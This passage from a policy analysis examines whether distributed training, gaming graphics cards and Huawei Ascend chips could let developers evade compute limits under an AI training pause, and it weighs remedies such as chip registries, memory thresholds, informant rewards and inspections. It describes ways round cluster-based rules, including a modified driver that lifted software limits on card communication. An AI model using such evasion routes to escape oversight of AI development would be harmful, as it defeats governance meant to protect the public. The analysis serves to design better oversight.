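However, Covenant-72B was easy to find because its developers advertised for participants, recorded their contributions on a public blockchain and released the model at several stages of training. A banned run could not recruit strangers openly without alerting the authorities, and many owners of expensive chips would not risk losing them. One organisation or government that owned all the sites would be more likely to attempt a secret run. This would be distributed training in Kryś and colleagues' sense, but without the huge data centres.

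### What this means for rules based on clusters

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that the physical signs of such training could fade within a decade. It also cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over computers everywhere.

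Mueller's argument would be strong if training could use any computers, but Covenant-72B needed eight of the most advanced chips at every site. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue, in defence of export controls, that low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips without reducing the number they need. The experiments by Charles and colleagues suggest that training across many scattered groups of chips takes more compute than training at one site. Scattered training does make searching for buildings less effective, so a pause would depend more heavily on tracking the chips themselves.

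*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study from MIRI, found that developers could avoid rules that apply only to larger clusters, though at a cost that rises with the size of the run. The model relies on experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters, so Rahman considers its exact figures very uncertain for the largest runs. Rahman recommends four remedies and rates how well each would work.

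| Remedy | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

A registry works well here because a scattered run wastes compute and so needs more chips, making it more likely that some of them are registered. However, many chips already in use cannot support the location checks. Rahman also mentions a proposed on-chip mechanism that would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with other approved chips. To stop low-communication training, the mechanism would have to restrict slow connections too.

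Informants become more useful as sites multiply, because people have to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. A hundred sites with five workers each would have as many insiders as one site with 500. The study says the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and Rahman would extend the act's rewards to people who report banned training runs. Financial investigators could also help, since they already look for people who split large payments into small ones to avoid reporting rules.

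Inspectors who find one site might learn where the others are. But training can survive the loss of a site, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

The memory limit is the newest of the four ideas. A cluster has to store the model it is training, so its memory limits the model's size, just as its speed limits the pace of training. Rahman criticises existing proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty, for defining clusters by speed alone, although the draft treaty also caps a cluster's memory. Under the study's proposal, owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. Rahman estimates that this would force someone evading the rules to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a run of 10^25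 operations by roughly half.

Rahman expects the limit to affect few ordinary users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But each Covenant-72B peer needed eight B200s, newer chips that together hold about 1,500 gigabytes. The limit would therefore have covered every participant in that run, along with any university or business that owns a server with eight B200s.

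## Consumer graphics cards and Chinese chips: training without the usual accelerators

Covenant-72B was trained without large data centres, but every participant needed eight of Nvidia's best AI chips, which a registry could track. A developer who wanted to avoid the registry would need other hardware. The main candidates are gaming graphics cards and the accelerators that China designs and makes for itself.

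### Pluralis's open runs

Pluralis Research, a start-up, trains language models on machines that volunteers connect over the internet. It has a commercial interest in showing that this method works. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $7.6 million from investors who saw the idea as a long shot.

Pluralis' first public run, in September 2025, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on only 36 billion tokens. More than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part over three weeks, according to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. The training took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, which 16 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform in three days.

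The main run of 2026 was about twenty times larger. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how 330 outside machines helped to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, between 14 May and 23 June. The run processed 500 billion tokens and took 3.08 × 10^22 operations. About 23 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same work in the same 40 days.

The cards ran at 24% of their combined peak speed during the most stable part of the run. For each unit of peak speed, they processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary H100 cluster training a similar model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training recovered from each disruption.

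The model's quality is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues report only its prediction error on the training data, because they wanted to test the system, not build a competitive model. The error ended at 2.41, slightly above that of a shorter reference run in a data centre. Both runs used the same compression methods, so comparing them shows how much unreliable machines affected the error, but not how much compression did. Pluralis also stopped training after 60,000 of a planned 154,900 steps.

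The hardware was only partly consumer-grade. Of the outside machines, 55% used Nvidia's two top gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The rest used workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a gaming computer.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran the first and last parts of the model on machines of its own that provided 30% of the total peak speed, and it supplied four of the machines for each of the five middle parts. If its machines for the middle parts were as fast as its others, the company supplied more than half of the total.

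A program called the Authorizer also controlled which machines could join. It checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it a part of the model, and issued a credential that soon expired. It admitted no more than about 60 outside machines at a time and rejected 99.98% of requests, mostly because the run was full. An authority that wanted to stop the run could have ordered Pluralis to stop renewing the credentials.

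### What gaming cards lack

The cores of a gaming card do the same arithmetic as those of an AI accelerator. The two differ mostly in memory and connections. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the RTX 5090 with Nvidia's H200 accelerator.

| | RTX 5090 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10^14 per second | 9.9 × 10^14 per second |
| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB |
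| Speed of memory | 1.8 TB per second | 4.8 TB per second |
| Link to other cards in the server | 128 GB per second | 900 GB per second |
| Power | 575 watts | 700 watts |

Memory is the hardest limit on training with consumer cards. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their gradients and a running record of earlier gradients. A 32-gigabyte card can therefore train a model of at most two billion parameters alone, and fewer in practice, because intermediate results also need memory. Methods like DiLoCo don't remove this limit, since each group of chips still has to hold the whole model.

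The slow links matter when several cards share a model. Nvidia's driver slows them further by stopping gaming cards from exchanging data directly, so the data has to pass through the server's main memory. Luo and colleagues removed this restriction with a modified driver, which raised the one-way speed from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. They removed a similar restriction on exchanges between servers by changing a small piece of Nvidia's software. If a proposal relies only on software to limit which chips can communicate, a capable owner may be able to remove the limit.

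### Splitting a model by layers

A model consists of layers that process the data in turn, so developers can put a few layers on each card and pass the results from one card to the next. This is called pipeline parallelism. Each card has to hold only its own layers, but in the usual form one broken card stops the whole pipeline.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of the same layers, and each batch of data goes to whichever is free, so faster machines receive more. If a machine drops out, the others holding the same layers take over its work, and machines can move to parts of the model that are short of them.

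They also found that large models suit slow connections better than small ones. In a simplified model, each layer multiplies two square tables of numbers with *n* rows and columns:

computation ∝ n³, data to send ∝ n²

If *n* doubles, each layer requires eight times as much computation but sends only four times as much data, so the card spends a smaller share of its time waiting for the network. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this by training a billion-parameter model on low-power T4 cards over connections slower than 200 megabits per second.

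Pluralis-8B was large enough to need compression as well. Without it, each card would have had to send 5,120 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens, or about 671 megabits, which would have taken 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that every layer's output fits a pattern known to both sender and receiver. A card therefore sends only about a hundredth of the numbers, and the receiver reconstructs the rest exactly. In the middle parts of the model, a typical batch took 139 milliseconds to communicate and 276 to compute.

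The copies of each part also have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the copies averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued, so averaging all the parameters took 400 steps. Keeping them similar gets harder as copies are added. The last part of the model was slowing down the whole run, but Avraham and colleagues kept it at 16 machines because more copies might have drifted apart.

### A cluster of gaming cards in one place

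Gaming cards work better when they are housed together. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s at first and 96 later. They chose these cards partly because policy and cost kept them from using Nvidia's newest data-centre chips.

The run took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations and 17.6 days. The cards reached 73% of their peak speed when 24 were used and about 59% when 96 were used, after allowing for the mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The run cost about $6,900, not counting failed attempts and earlier experiments. On 15 tests, the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, from 2024, and came close to its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

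Utilisation this high depends on the model being small. The model had to be split into only two or four pieces, which kept communication between the cards to a minimum. A larger model would need more pieces and more communication.

MIRI's draft treaty sets its registration threshold at 16 H100s, which are as fast as about 76 RTX 5090s. It would therefore have required the owner of the Puro-2B clusters to register the one with 96 cards but not the one with 24. Rahman's proposed memory limit, read literally, would miss both because it counts only high-bandwidth memory, and the RTX 5090 uses a cheaper kind. A pause that relied on a memory limit would have to count every type of memory that can hold a model during training.

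### How many cards a large run would need

A run's card-days equal its total operations divided by the operations one card performs in a day. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, an RTX 5090 performs about 7.2 × 10^18 operations a day, compared with 3.4 × 10^19 for an H100. The table also shows the RTX 5090 at the speeds achieved in the two 2026 runs.

| Hardware | Card-days for 10^24 | Card-days for 10^25 | Cards needed to reach 10^25 in 90 days |
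|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% | 29,000 | 290,000 | 3,300 |
| RTX 5090 at 40% | 138,000 | 1.4 million | 15,300 |
| RTX 5090 at Puro-2B's speed | 56,000 | 560,000 | 6,200 |
| RTX 5090 at Pluralis-8B's 24% | 230,000 | 2.3 million | 25,600 |

A secret cluster of 15,300 gaming cards in one building would be easier to find than an equivalent cluster of H100s. The cards alone would draw 8.8 megawatts, almost four times as much as the H100s, and the servers and cooling would probably bring the site's total above 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites start to detect data centres.

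Spreading the cards among homes would hide the power use but make the training harder. Pluralis would need about 400 times as many outside machines as it ran at once in 2026, and they would be difficult to coordinate. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and training each one takes about 51 gigabytes of memory, which requires two RTX 5090s. If 25,600 cards trained a model of that shape, about 100 copies of each layer would have to be kept in sync, and Pluralis was reluctant to go beyond 16.

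A run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit, looks much more feasible. At Puro-2B's speed, 620 cards could finish it in 90 days. It would cost about $410,000 by Luo and colleagues' method, roughly a quarter of the cost on H800s at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Luo and colleagues' price for an RTX 5090 is low, however, because it spreads the cost of buying and powering the card over five years. Few people can rent these cards at that price, since Nvidia's licence restricts their use in data centres.

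### What it would take to track them

Manufacturers ship tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year. Most are much slower than an RTX 5090, and Nvidia does not publish sales of each model, so outsiders don't know exactly how many of the fastest ones exist. Koopmanschap and Barten note that general-purpose chips lack the built-in security that many monitoring schemes depend on.

A registry of individual cards would have to track them through shops, homes and second-hand sales. Suppose a country had a million RTX 5090s and could locate 98% of them. The missing 20,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about ten weeks at 40% utilisation, if someone managed to gather them. Almost all of them would be missing only because their owners had moved house or sold a computer. Shavit and MIRI both reject monitoring personal computers, and the benefit seems too small to justify it.

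American export rules already cover the RTX 5090, the top consumer card, because its speed in 4-bit arithmetic gives it a score of about 6,700, well over the cut-off for gaming cards. But export rules only require checks at the border. A pause could instead require sellers to report unusually large orders and owners to register large groups of cards. These requirements would cover a cluster like the one that trained Puro-2B without affecting gamers. They would miss a network of volunteers who each owned one card, though organisers would still have to recruit them.

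Post-training could use even more ordinary machines. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Apple computers generated the answers a model learned from, while a data-centre chip updated the model's parameters. Generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time in this kind of training, so a registry of AI accelerators would not cover most of the work, though it would still include the chip that updates the model.

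Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet limits how small a model regulators can control, at least where enforcement relies on large data centres. The results with gaming cards support this conclusion for models of a few billion parameters, but they are much weaker evidence about frontier models.

### Models trained on Huawei's chips

Chinese accelerators are a more serious alternative than consumer graphics cards, because they are built for data centres and have fast memory and links between chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best known. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, peaks at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or four-fifths of an H100's peak.

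In April 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that it had trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. All the parameters work on every token, so the run took:

6 × (1.35 × 10^11) × (1.32 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This is slightly above the EU's threshold and more than ten times MIRI's limit. Huawei reported that the chips reached over 50% of their peak speed. A month later it described training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Such models are harder to run efficiently because the chips have to exchange more data. Huawei sells the chips, so it has a reason to present these results favourably.

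Other companies have had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but kept running into technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei chips for inference. In January 2026 Zhipu, another Chinese developer, announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. That shows the chips can work for an outside customer, but image generators usually need far less compute than leading language models.

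### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Chinese production vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export control office, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory may limit how many 910C chips Huawei can make. Each chip uses eight stacks of this memory, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 chips, in addition to any Huawei could build with stockpiled memory.

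Even the lowest of these figures is large enough to matter for a pause. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would have about as much computing power as 158,000 H100s. In one cluster at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in 19 days.

### Why a treaty could reach chips that export rules cannot

Huawei can sell Ascend chips to companies in China without exporting them or getting American approval. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break US rules, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. The department has no practical way to enforce those rules inside China, but it can restrict the machines and memory that Chinese factories import. These restrictions limit how many chips the factories make but don't show where the chips go.

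A treaty that China joined could cover Chinese chips like any others. MIRI's draft sets its hardware limit by speed, so the limit applies no matter who makes the chip. Advanced chip production in China is concentrated in a few factories, mainly SMIC's, and inspectors could count wafers and memory stacks there as they would in Taiwan or South Korea.

China would have to open some of its most sensitive factories and declare the chips it had already made and any unfinished parts in storage. Inspectors would also have to adapt their tools. The experiments that identified training from a chip's power use used Nvidia's H200, and software trained on one chip may not recognise the same work on another. If China stayed out, other countries would depend on satellites and intelligence, which can find a site as large as Huawei's at Horinger but cannot show what is being trained there.

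### The distance to the frontier

The table compares the runs with the 4.6 × 10^26 operations of Grok-3, released in 2025. Leading models have probably grown since.

| Hardware | Run | Operations | Grok-3 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards in one cluster | Puro-2B, 2026 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 27,000 times as many |
| Gaming, workstation and data-centre cards over the internet | Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 15,000 times as many |
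| Huawei Ascend chips | Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 43 times as many |

If Pluralis's runs grew twentyfold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for internet training as a whole, they would pass 10^24 operations in about August 2027. So far they have not kept that pace. According to Pluralis's *What is Agora?*, the model in the company's September 2026 run had 13 billion parameters but was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens. The run therefore took about a sixth as many operations as Pluralis-8B.

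Gaming cards are therefore a problem mainly for a pause with a threshold near MIRI's, though the problem gets worse as algorithms improve. Chinese accelerators are a problem at any threshold now under discussion. Huawei has already done a training run of more than 10^25 operations on its chips, and the chips it produces in a year could support one well beyond 10^26. A pause without China would therefore leave out a country that can train large models on its own chips.
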